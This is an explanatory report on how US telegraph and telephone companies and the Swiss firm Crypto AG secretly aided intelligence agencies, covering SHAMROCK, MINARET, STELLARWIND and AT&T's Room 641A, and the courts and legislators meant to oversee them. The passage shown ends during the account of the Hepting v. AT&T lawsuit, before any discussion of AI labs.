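# How companies secretly helped surveillance and intelligence agencies, and what it means for AI labs

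## What secret cooperation is and who is meant to check it

Secret cooperation is help that a company gives a state agency while hiding it from its customers, the public and most of the people whose job is to oversee the agency. The help can be copies of customers' messages, access to a cable, a product with a deliberate flaw, or years of engineering work on a secret aircraft. In the United States, the agency has most often been the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and makes and breaks codes. The documented cases since 1945 involve telegraph and telephone companies, internet firms, a Swiss maker of cipher machines and aircraft manufacturers. Similar questions now arise about the US government's dealings with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

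Cooperation can be more or less secret. A firm that sells laptops to an army under a published contract is not cooperating secretly, nor is one that answers a police warrant and later tells the customer. In many of the cases that follow, a court or a few legislators knew roughly what was happening, while customers knew nothing.

### How companies come to help

Companies have come to help agencies in five ways. The way a company became involved determines whether it could have refused and what written records the arrangement left.

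- A company helps voluntarily when it consents without a legal order and without payment. Three US telegraph companies did this from August 1945 to May 1975, giving the Army and later the NSA copies of international telegrams. They agreed although their own lawyers had advised that the scheme would be illegal in peacetime, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a product of the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.
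- A company helps for money when the agency buys access or a change to a product. Leaked budget papers record NSA payments to telephone companies, AT&T among them. The security firm RSA reportedly took a payment to favour a random-number generator suspected of containing a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever knows of it read what the product protects.
- A company helps under compulsion when the law requires it. In the programme called PRISM, internet firms such as Google and Facebook handed over stored messages after receiving directives. These were secret legal orders under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the part of that law that let the government surveil foreigners abroad, with US companies' help, without individual warrants.
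- An agency that secretly owns the company needs nobody's consent. US intelligence and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became joint owners of the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in 1970, as the Swiss parliament's intelligence overseers set out in GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).
- A company may build a secret system under contract, as Lockheed did with the U-2 spy plane for the CIA. The agency is itself the customer here, so the firm deceives no buyer. The people in the dark are the public and most of Congress.

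In practice, willing and compelled cooperation overlap. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* takes its title from NSA officials' praise for the company. But *What's a Little (or a Lot) Cooperation Among Spies?* (2015), from the national security blog emptywheel, pointed out that the NSA had an ordinary FISA order when AT&T helped it tap internet traffic at the United Nations headquarters, and that any carrier serving the building would have had to comply. An eager company and a reluctant one can give the same help under the same order. A company's attitude can also change. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, found that how easily the government obtains data varies significantly from company to company and over time.

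### Why agencies need companies

Eoyang, a former staff member of the House of Representatives' intelligence committee, writes that electronic surveillance in this century would be impossible without private industry. The most obvious reason is that private firms own most of the cables that carry messages and the servers that store them. Access to one point on a network can also give access to many people's communications. In the early 1970s, for example, the US drug enforcement bureau wanted to hear calls to South America from a few public telephones in New York, but concluded that it could not legally tap them. The NSA monitored the international links instead. The Church Committee found that this gave the NSA access to international calls from cities all over the country that passed through New York.

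Firms also have engineers and factories that governments lack. Governments came to rely on firms more after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* attributes this partly to new threats and partly to a political climate that had favoured privatisation since the end of the Cold War.

A company has its customers' trust, which an agency cannot create for itself. A Middle Eastern government that would hardly have bought cipher machines from the CIA might well buy them from a company in neutral Switzerland. GPDel notes that foreign services can have an interest in working under a Swiss firm's cover for this reason. Companies hide their cooperation to keep that trust. They compete in a global market, as Eoyang observes, and have to reassure customers at home and abroad that their data is private.

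### The overseers, and when they began

None of the specialised overseers of intelligence existed in August 1945. There were only the ordinary courts and legislatures that had no committee devoted to intelligence.

Courts check surveillance mainly through warrants. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a warrant is a judge's permission to search, given on evidence of probable cause. But judges rule only on disputes that someone brings to them. In 1976 the Church Committee wrote that nobody had yet gone to court to challenge the NSA's programmes involving Americans, so no court had settled whether they needed warrants.

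Congress created the FISA Court in 1978 to approve national-security wiretaps. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials seeking an ordinary FISA order must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead approved general procedures for up to a year, and the government picked the targets. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection was still going on in December under an approval from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

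A company that receives a directive can contest it before the FISA Court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. The target normally does not know the directive exists, so the company is the only party outside government with both the knowledge and the legal standing to object. A company that is glad to help removes this check without anyone noticing.

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House of Representatives followed in 1977. Before then, a few senior members of other committees dealt with the agencies, mostly informally. President Truman had founded the NSA in 1952 by a Top Secret directive, and more than twenty years later no statute defined its work. When the Church Committee began, it assigned two staff members to investigate the NSA. One was L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer, who recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*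 that foreign intelligence was unfamiliar to many of the new staff.

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators inside an agency who report to its head and to Congress. The Army had one long before Congress passed the law behind the modern system in 1978. Congress created a statutory inspector general for the CIA in 1989. Inspectors general have close access to their agency's files, but much of what they write is secret.

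The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2004, reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on rights. Its members can see classified data, and the board has played a major part in exposing misuse of Section 702, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In 2025 President Trump removed two members and the chair left, leaving one member. The Record reported that the board could not open new projects without a quorum. A federal judge ruled the removals illegal that May, but the D.C. Circuit put the ruling on hold in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The dispute continued into 2026, when James (2026) sided with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence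 of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

Switzerland's parliament has had a six-member Control Delegation (GPDel in German) since 1992. The delegation's *Intelligence Oversight in Switzerland* (2016) explains that the government may not withhold secret information from it, but that it can only recommend changes, not order them. Its right to see secret files is of limited use when it does not know which files to ask for, as the case of Crypto AG shows. Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information from 1993 that foreign services owned the company. The delegation followed a police inquiry into the firm in 1994 and examined cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but did not learn of this on any of those occasions.

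West Germany's parliament got a form of oversight in 1956, through a group of trusted members that rested on an informal understanding between the government and the parliamentary parties. The Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2014) dates the first statutory panel to 1978 and its far-reaching powers to 1999. The BND bought into Crypto AG in 1970, eight years before the creation of the statutory panel, which would have had a legal claim to hear about the purchase. A separate body, the G 10 Commission, decides whether individual intrusions on private post and telecommunications are necessary and permissible, according to the Bundestag's *Bodies exercising scrutiny*.

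### Classification and the state secrets privilege

The US executive branch classifies information when it expects that its release would damage national security. The levels, from least to most expected damage, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A reader needs both a clearance for the level and a need to know the information. A special access programme further limits access to people named on a list. The executive branch therefore decides, for the most part, who may learn of the secret programmes it runs.

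The state secrets privilege is the US government's power to keep evidence out of court because disclosing it would harm national security. Once a judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out no matter how badly the other side needs it. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) explains that the privilege belongs to the government alone, so a company can neither invoke nor waive it.

Judges examine such claims but do not always read the documents behind them. The Supreme Court set the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, when it upheld the secrecy of an Air Force report on a crash that had killed three civilians, without reading the report. Years later, the daughter of one of the dead found the declassified report on the internet and alleged that it contained nothing about secret equipment. A federal court dismissed the new suit, partly because the report might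 reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

Two further rules affect companies. The first is that courts will not hear suits over secret espionage agreements, which dates to an 1876 case brought by a Civil War spy's estate. In 2011 the Supreme Court extended that reasoning to a dispute over a stealth-aircraft contract and granted relief to neither side. The second, from a 2022 Supreme Court decision, is that a court cannot treat apparently public information as outside the privilege if the government has never confirmed or denied it, so a plaintiff may be unable to prove in court what newspapers have already reported.

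### The evidence, and the cases nobody can study

Because these rules keep so much out of sight, knowledge of secret cooperation comes from an odd mixture of sources, with different faults.

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, but sworn testimony depends on who is still available to question and what they remember. The Church Committee (1975) examined the only three NSA officials who had substantial knowledge of the telegram programme, and company lawyers helped to reconstruct thirty years of events. Lawsuits can force the release of documents and sworn statements until the government invokes the state secrets privilege. Court rulings carry weight because the judges saw classified evidence, though the FISA Court's opinions are usually released months late and with passages blacked out.

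Leaked documents are valuable because officials wrote them for each other, but they are incomplete. The NSA papers on its telecom partners use code names, so reporters had to work out which companies they referred to. An agency's own history is fuller but more likely to favor the agency. GPDel had no doubt that the American history of the Crypto AG operation was authentic, but found that some of its details about Switzerland were demonstrably false. Declassified files are selective too, because the agency that kept the secret usually chooses what to release.

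Mathematical analysis needs no access to secrets, and anyone with the training can check it. It can show that a product's design leaves room for a backdoor, but not who holds the key or what the designers intended. Official statistics show the scale of surveillance but not the circumstances. Nextgov, citing the intelligence agencies' annual report, reported that FBI searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025, but those totals don't show how many of the searches were justified. Contracts, which matter most for the AI labs, record what the parties agreed to do, but not what they then did.

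All of this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers can study only the cases that came to light, and those are unlikely to be typical. A programme that runs for decades, involves many people or ends in a lawsuit is more likely to surface than a brief arrangement among a few people, and a company that quietly refused may leave no trace. Records have also been lost. Between 2011 and 2014, Swiss intelligence destroyed papers from its dealings with foreign partner services, although the rules required it to keep them, and GPDel could not guarantee that all the important documents on Crypto AG had survived. A company's absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that it never took part. The known cases can show how such arrangements worked and which overseers missed them, but not how common secret cooperation is, how long it usually lasts or how often it stays hidden.

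## What Congress's investigators found about the telegram companies

During the Second World War, US military censors screened all the traffic of the international telegraph companies and passed copies of foreign messages to military intelligence. That arrangement would end with the war, so in August 1945 the Army asked the companies to continue part of it voluntarily. The request began a telegram programme, code-named SHAMROCK, that lasted thirty years. The Church Committee thought it was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from testimony to two congressional inquiries in 1975 and 1976, and from government files that surfaced after many of the witnesses had testified.

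### The approach and the assurances

Two representatives of the Army Signal Security Agency went to New York on August 18, 1945, to ask the telegram companies to help intercept telegrams. ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A Western Union vice president agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. The Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT's president gave in, provided that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

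The legal obstacle was Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which barred people who handled interstate or foreign messages from divulging them. Army and Navy lawyers had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted these would stand up in a civil court. They also feared the communications union, which had often reported them for minor breaches of the rules and might expose a major one.

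The Church Committee found no document showing that Attorney General Tom C. Clark ever gave the companies the assurances they had asked for. ITT and Western Union nevertheless began taking part in the interception by September 1, and RCA by October 9. The committee's summary inferred from this that the assurances had "apparently" come. Snider, who drafted the chapter, later wrote that, according to the Army's memoranda, the programme began without an opinion from Clark. In March 1946 an Army officer still described Western Union and RCA as in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the work was legal.

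By 1947 the companies wanted promises from the President as well. On December 16, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA. He said he was speaking for President Truman and assured them they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. Only Congress could give them protection that would outlast an administration, as it did for telephone companies in 2008.

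In June 1948, Forrestal's office proposed an amendment to Section 605 that would have let agencies chosen by the President obtain the messages of foreign governments. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in a closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The amendment went no further. The attempt suggests that officials shared the companies' doubts about the law, although they may only have wanted to calm the executives.

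The companies asked again in 1949. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, told them that the President and the Attorney General had approved. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of any later request, so for the next 26 years the companies relied on promises from an administration that left office in 1953.

### How the telegrams reached the NSA

A retired RCA executive who had helped set up the arrangement testified that the Army first proposed tapping the company's overseas lines, which he considered unworkable. The Army then asked for RCA employees to pick out the foreign messages. He did not want them involved, so he agreed to hand over punched paper tapes of every customer's international messages, which Army staff sorted on the company's premises.

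ITT also supplied nearly all its international traffic, though practice differed between offices. George McMullen, a supervisor in Washington, said in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications by the FBI and NSA* (1976) that employees there pulled only the cables for countries on a typewritten list. They put these in an envelope, which went to the accounting department.

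Western Union's own employees in New York selected foreign messages and photographed them on a microfilm machine in the transmission room, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. From 1959 the company also let men who said they were from Army intelligence copy everything sent to one country. None of the three firms carried domestic telegrams, and the Church Committee had no evidence that the NSA received any from another source.

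While the messages were on paper, staff sorted them by hand, using codes in the headings to find foreign targets because there were too many messages to select by content. One former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles of punched tape". RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and ITT followed in about 1965. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's tapes electronically, so it could pick out any telegram that mentioned a particular person.

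Couriers took the magnetic tapes from New York to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and returned them the same day. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television-tape business, where the NSA could copy them. The CIA pulled out in 1973 because its general counsel was uneasy about operations inside the United States, and the NSA found another location.

The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. That figure covers only the messages that reached an analyst after sorting. The committee could not obtain a total for all thirty years.

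### From foreign targets to Americans

The NSA used watch lists of names, words and phrases to select messages from all its intercepts. Most of the names were foreign, but in the early 1960s the FBI began submitting the names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service used the lists to look for threats to the President.

The major expansion came in October 1967, when the Army asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented". Over the next six years, about 1,200 American names appeared on the resulting list. The FBI supplied about 950 of them. The people listed included members of radical groups, celebrities and ordinary protesters. Analysts picked up a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia and messages about a peace concert.

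In July 1969 the NSA gave the work a charter and a code name, MINARET. The charter required staff to leave the agency's name and the usual serial numbers off reports about Americans. The NSA said it did this to protect its sources and people's privacy. The Church Committee found that the agency handled these often innocuous messages more secretively than its most sensitive foreign intercepts, and concluded that it was also hiding its part in activities outside its normal mission.

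The lists produced about 2,000 reports for other agencies, but no evidence of significant foreign support for domestic dissidents. Lew Allen, the NSA's director, said the agency's work had helped prevent a major terrorist act. An FBI official who had received the reports thought they contained little of value. The telegraph companies were only one source of the intercepts, so not all of the reports could have come from their tapes.

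MINARET ended before SHAMROCK did. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could not order wiretaps on domestic organisations without a warrant, even for national security. The following year, the government dropped a criminal case rather than reveal details of the watch list in court. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA in October 1973 that the monitoring was legally questionable, and the agency stopped accepting Americans' names for it. The companies kept giving telegrams to the NSA until Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. According to the NSA, the programme no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown.

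### How the committee found out

Snider and a colleague, Peter Fenn, spent weeks investigating the NSA without making progress. Retired employees complained to them about parking spaces and colleagues who cheated on their hours, but knew nothing about surveillance of Americans. Then, in May 1975, a presidential commission on the CIA passed on a compilation, about 800 pages long, of that agency's past abuses. It mentioned the NSA twice, once about the New York office for copying telegrams and once about a CIA request to monitor antiwar activists.

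Snider asked the NSA about the New York office and waited weeks for an answer. The agency then offered to brief only the committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, John Tower. After newspaper stories appeared that summer, the NSA wanted to give its side and agreed to brief Snider. The official who briefed him acknowledged that the tapes included Americans' telegrams, but said that in practice nobody looked at them.

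Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, gave a fuller account at his home in September. He told Snider that the NSA had selected the communications of some Americans by name and would have searched the telegrams in the same way. He worried most about the companies. He argued that if the committee exposed them, they would face embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, and other firms would refuse for years to help intelligence agencies.

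Snider came to share that view and recommended keeping the companies' names out of the report. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, disagreed because the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. President Ford called senators to ask them not to publish, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to the committee in person.

At a hearing recorded in the Church Committee's *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights* (1976), Church responded to the argument that other companies would become reluctant to help. He said companies should hesitate at least long enough to find out whether a request was lawful. Tower agreed that the programme had been "wrong and without the law", but he thought disclosure served no useful purpose and would help an adversary.

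The committee voted to publish, and Church read the report, names included, into the record on November 6, 1975. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had published material over a president's objection that it was classified. He remembered the vote as largely along party lines. At the hearing, however, Barry Goldwater said he was one of three members who had voted against release, and Richard Schweiker, a fellow Republican, said he had voted for it.

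### Who knew, and what the witnesses missed

Few people understood the whole programme. Many NSA employees knew it existed, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. Two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975, and neither knew what the agency did with the telegrams. Tordella testified that, as far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of SHAMROCK. He had briefed Schlesinger in 1973 and was "quite sure" that an earlier defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had also known.

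At first, only two or three people at each company knew about the arrangement, apart from the employees who handled the messages. Later executives inherited it and assumed it was valid. Some RCA and ITT employees in Washington believed they were helping the FBI.

The companies could not find a written agreement with the government, and nobody the committee interviewed at the companies remembered any assurances. The committee learned of the 1947 and 1949 meetings from Robert Andrews, a Defense Department lawyer who testified with the papers in his possession. The evidence of Truman's approval is what Forrestal and Johnson told the companies. The sworn testimony was strongest on matters the witnesses had handled themselves, such as RCA's decision to hand over whole tapes.

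In March 1976, with the final report about to go to press, the Defense Department told the committee that a lower-level NSA employee had produced a file on SHAMROCK. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. They supplied much of the story of 1945 and 1948, including ITT's first refusal and the failed amendment. Months earlier, Church had told the public that the government never introduced any such legislation. The chairmen of both Judiciary Committees had known about the programme in 1948, though Senator Gary Hart had also said months earlier that Congress learned of it only in 1975. The NSA had assured the committee that it had already seen all the agency's documents on the subject. Snider found the late discoveries "highly suspicious" but had no time to investigate.

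Testimony about Western Union International differs from the written record, though the witness may have been honest. Thomas Greenish, an executive vice president of the company, testified to a House subcommittee, as recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976). He said that he found the microfilm machine in early 1965, asked an NSA man for written authority and had the machine removed within days, and that the company had turned over nothing since. According to NSA documents, a different vice president discovered the machine in February 1968. The Church Committee also found that the NSA went on receiving copies of every message to one country until 1972. Greenish may have misremembered the date, or there may have been two discoveries. He had made no notes in 1965 that could settle the question.

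### The companies' defence

That House subcommittee, led by Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat, had opened its own investigation in the summer of 1975. The Ford administration resisted it. Five current and former FBI and NSA employees refused to testify, citing executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold information from Congress. Western Union International withheld subpoenaed documents on the same ground, at the Attorney General's request. Greenish's lawyer had hoped that Congress and the executive branch would resolve the dispute themselves, but Greenish brought the documents to the hearing on March 3, 1976.

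The companies' main defence was that they had acted out of patriotism and received nothing in return. The NSA agreed that it had given them neither money nor favours. The companies also said they had believed the government wanted only foreign intelligence. The Church Committee accepted that the NSA never told them it was using Americans' telegrams, but found no sign that they had asked. That belief is a weak excuse for RCA and ITT, which were handing over their American customers' messages along with the foreign ones.

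George Knapp, who had become president of ITT World Communications in September 1975, told the House Committee on Government Operations that Section 605 allowed disclosure to lawful authority and that Forrestal's request had met that condition. He had no personal knowledge of the programme and relied on press reports, the Senate's findings and talks with the firm's chairman. Abzug asked whether he would hand over the same material today under the same statute. Knapp said that the decision would be difficult, that he would consult a lawyer and that he would like Congress to clarify the law. His confidence that the disclosure had been legal is hard to reconcile with the companies' repeated requests for protection between 1945 and 1949.

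By then 17 people had brought a class action against the companies. Snider, who watched one of the hearings, felt that the executives were getting "a bum rap". Writing 23 years later as the CIA's inspector general, he judged that firms had kept working with intelligence agencies, but with written agreements and more lawyers involved.

### The push for a law

The hearings also showed how little law governed the NSA. Its general counsel, Roy Banner, told senators that he thought the watch list had been legal at the time. Senator Walter Mondale replied that he was worried because the agency's officials "still think it is legal", according to the Church Committee. The Supreme Court's 1972 ruling had not settled whether a president needed a warrant to spy on foreign powers and their agents. The committee warned in its final report that no statute expressly prohibited the watch list and that the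 executive could revive it at any time.

Senators on both sides of the argument over disclosure wanted legislation. Charles Mathias, a Republican, promised at the November hearing that extending the law to the NSA would be one of the committee's "cardinal recommendations". Telephone surveillance needed clearer rules too. AT&T had told Abzug's subcommittee that it allowed a national-security wiretap whenever the FBI's director sent a letter saying it was necessary, and that it never looked into the reasons.

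Congress responded in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). SHAMROCK was only one of the reasons for the law, since the Senate investigation had also covered warrantless FBI wiretaps and the CIA's opening of mail. After FISA, a company asked to help with national-security wiretapping inside the United States could often expect a judge's order, whereas the telegraph companies had accepted a defence secretary's word.

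## What a technician's testimony and the lawsuits showed about phone-company wiretapping

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several of the largest US telephone companies accepted the executive branch's assurances in place of the court orders FISA had introduced. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications on American soil without FISA Court orders. The programme, code-named STELLARWIND, ran until January 2007.

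The first evidence of the phone companies' role in the wiretapping came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who gave lawyers engineering documents about one building in San Francisco. In 2008, Congress passed a law that ended the resulting lawsuits against the companies but also ordered a review of the programme. The Inspectors General of the Defense Department, Justice Department, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence produced a classified report in three volumes and a shorter public one. The most detailed account of the companies is a Top Secret draft from March 2009 by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. It gives the NSA's perspective and refers to the companies only as A to G.

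### How the NSA enlisted the carriers

The President's order covered the content of phone calls and internet messages, and metadata such as who contacted whom and when. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism, but its own staff made that judgement. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days, according to the inspectors general's public *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*. By January 2007 the NSA had targeted about 37,700 phone numbers and email addresses for content collection, 8 percent of them for US targets.

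Most international calls passed through a small number of privately owned switches. The NSA calculated that three companies could give it access to about 81 percent of the calls into and out of the country: 39 percent through Company A, 28 percent through Company B and 14 percent through Company C. The journalist Julian Sanchez wrote that experts thought A and B were almost certainly AT&T and Verizon. EFF's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2019), a court filing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contains regulators' figures that support this. In 1999 AT&T handled 15.9 billion minutes of international calls, MCI WorldCom (later bought by Verizon) 11.4 billion and Sprint 5.5 billion. These are almost exactly the proportions of A, B and C, which suggests that Company C was Sprint.

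Companies A and B asked the NSA "what can we do to help?" before Bush had signed anything. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records around September 11 and offered to share them. The NSA had no authority to accept the records and suggested that the company offer them to the FBI. On October 8, the NSA told the staff who dealt with A, B and C to ask for their cooperation, and all three companies agreed within days. Elsewhere in the draft, though, calls from A and B start arriving on October 6, before the NSA had asked. The NSA already received some calls from these companies under older authorities, so it may have expanded that existing collection.

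General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, sent the first letters on October 16. In them he asked for international communications, call records and internet data, and said that the President had authorised the help with the Attorney General's legal concurrence. The NSA had prepared 147 such letters by December 2006, most of them when the President renewed his order.

| Company | Letters | Response |
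|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Agreed in October 2001 |
| B | 44 | Agreed in October 2001 |
| C | 46 | Agreed in October 2001, but asked for more legal cover in 2003 |
| D, an internet provider | 11 | Gave a limited amount of email content in 2003 |
| E | 2 | Its chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel later declined |
| F, an internet provider | 0 | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General, and stayed out over liability |
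| G | 0 | Wanted an outside lawyer's opinion, and the NSA dropped the request |

NSA staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary. The NSA gave up on Company G because its staff thought the risk of letting another lawyer in on the secret outweighed what the company could offer. This secrecy made it harder for a company to check whether the request was legal. Company C had been helping for more than a year and a half when its general counsel asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General and an order to comply. In August 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft wrote that the request was lawful and directed the company to comply.

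The companies could not see how little legal work supported the assurances. Ashcroft had approved the first presidential order on the day he learned of the programme. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, did not complete an opinion on the programme until November 2, more than two weeks after Hayden's first letters. John Yoo, who wrote it, was the only lawyer in that office who knew of the programme. His successors found that he had ignored a part of FISA that allows 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant to limit surveillance in wartime too. They also found that he had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. When the NSA's own lawyers asked to read the opinion, the Vice President's counsel, David Addington, refused.

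The programme cost about $146 million between the 2002 and 2006 budget years. About $102 million of that went to obtaining data, including set-up costs, and the budget also paid for partnerships with companies. For this reason, Sanchez questioned whether "volunteer" was the right word for what the carriers did. The published totals do not show what any one company received or whether it made a profit.

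Some of the people responsible for overseeing the NSA knew about the programme. Hayden briefed four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on October 25, 2001, and the FISA Court's chief judge in January 2002. But the government brought no case about the programme to the court, so the judge could not rule on it. The White House did not let the NSA's inspector general learn of the programme until August 2002. By January 2007, 3,033 people had been cleared to know about it, including 60 in Congress.

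### The Justice Department's revolt

By March 2004, new leaders at the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that three of the four kinds of collection were legally defensible, but that the fourth, the bulk collection of internet metadata, violated FISA and the criminal wiretap law. Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the next renewal. Comey later told the Senate that the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the President's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside on the night of March 10 to get his signature, and that Ashcroft also refused.

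Gonzales signed the renewal himself the next day. Addington asked Hayden, "Will you do it?" According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, Hayden decided to continue because members of Congress had supported the programme at a briefing the day before, he valued its results, and the NSA's lawyers considered it legal. Comey, the FBI's director and other senior officials prepared to resign. On March 19, Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped collecting it a week later. The NSA resumed in July, after the FISA Court signed an order giving it essentially the same authority.

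The companies had a small clue that something was wrong. In its letters of March 12, the NSA said the President's counsel had approved the programme, but every earlier renewal had carried the Attorney General's approval. A careful company lawyer might have asked why, but the inspector general's chapter on the companies doesn't mention anyone who did.

### Inside Room 641A

Klein's evidence concerned the machinery. He had worked for AT&T for 22 years, and his last job was in a building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco, where AT&T's internet service connected to other companies' networks. Klein, in *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, described an arrangement that worked as follows:

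1. Fibre-optic cables brought internet traffic into the building and down to AT&T's routers on the seventh floor.
2. In early 2003, AT&T rerouted some of these cables through a cabinet of optical splitters. Copper wires give off a signal that an eavesdropper can pick up from outside, but fibre does not, so someone who wants to monitor it has to divert some of the light.
3. Each splitter divided the light into two weaker beams carrying the same data. One beam continued to its destination.
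4. The other beam went to Room 641A on the sixth floor, a locked room of about 24 by 48 feet.
5. The equipment in the room included routers, servers and a Narus STA 6400, a machine that analyses internet traffic in real time. Its maker advertised "complete visibility for all internet applications".

The copying caused no measurable delay, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), so customers would not have noticed it.

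Klein saw part of this himself. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Mark Klein* (Klein, 2006) explains that he maintained the fibre-optic cables and knew that a splitter was diverting a copy of the traffic. He also knew that ordinary technicians could not enter the room and that a single management-level technician worked there. In a public statement in April 2006, he said that a manager had told him in 2002 to expect a visit from an NSA agent, who would interview a technician for a special job. Klein met the agent and later learned that the same technician was installing the equipment in the room. This is his most direct evidence of the NSA's involvement. He never saw what the machines selected or where they sent it.

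The AT&T documents described the engineering. A 60-page wiring plan from December 2002 included a diagram of light going from the splitters to an "SG3 Secure Room" and an equipment list with the Narus machine on it. Instructions from January 2003 explained how to insert splitters into live circuits. Another document listed 16 connections that AT&T had rerouted in February 2003. These linked AT&T to other networks and exchange points, including Sprint, Level 3 and Qwest. The passages Klein quoted do not mention the NSA.

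Klein sometimes went further than his evidence. He took the "3" in the room's name as a sign that other cities had similar rooms, and he had heard rumours of ones in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. He wrote that the system was spying on "the entire internet", but his documents covered AT&T's links in one building. In 2004 he thought the room belonged to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, but he dropped that idea after newspapers revealed the NSA programme. He also guessed then that the data went to an Army base in Virginia, which was probably wrong because the NSA did all of STELLARWIND's analysis at its headquarters in Maryland.

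J. Scott Marcus, a former internet adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, examined Klein's account and the documents for the customers who sued AT&T. In a 40-page statement released by the court, he concluded that the installation was most likely for government surveillance (Salon, 2006). A former employee at AT&T's network centre in Missouri had independently given Salon a similar description. Marcus also reasoned that AT&T seemed to have more sites than it would need to catch only international traffic. EFF's *AT&T's Role in Dragnet Surveillance of Millions of Its Customers* puts his estimate at 15 to 20 sites, possibly more, covering probably well over half of AT&T's purely domestic traffic. The documents support his account of what the equipment could do, but his national estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates from one building.

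The NSA inspector general's draft describes a similar system, though it never mentions Folsom Street. For internet messages, NSA staff sent their targets' identifiers directly to "equipment installed at company-controlled locations". Hayden said that the NSA did not collect purely domestic communications, which seems to conflict with Marcus's estimate. Both men could be right if they were describing different stages. A splitter copies everything on a fibre, including domestic messages, and a filter then keeps only some of it. When defending the bulk collection of metadata, NSA lawyers argued that the agency did not "acquire" a communication until someone selected it. The customers who sued considered the copying itself illegal. Klein could testify only about the copying.

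### From the newspaper to the courtroom

On December 16, 2005, the New York Times reported that Bush had let the NSA eavesdrop without warrants. Bush confirmed part of the programme in a radio address the next day. The newspaper had held the story for more than a year after the White House argued that publication would harm national security.

Klein had written down what he knew in January 2004, and the article persuaded him that the programme was far larger than he had thought. On January 20, 2006, he brought documents to EFF's office in San Francisco, where Kevin Bankston, an EFF lawyer, interviewed him. Bankston (2006) swore in *Declaration of Kevin S. Bankston* that nobody at EFF had been in contact with Klein before, and that EFF was already investigating a possible case. EFF filed *Hepting v. AT&T* on behalf of AT&T customers on January 31. Klein handed over complete copies of the documents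 four weeks later.

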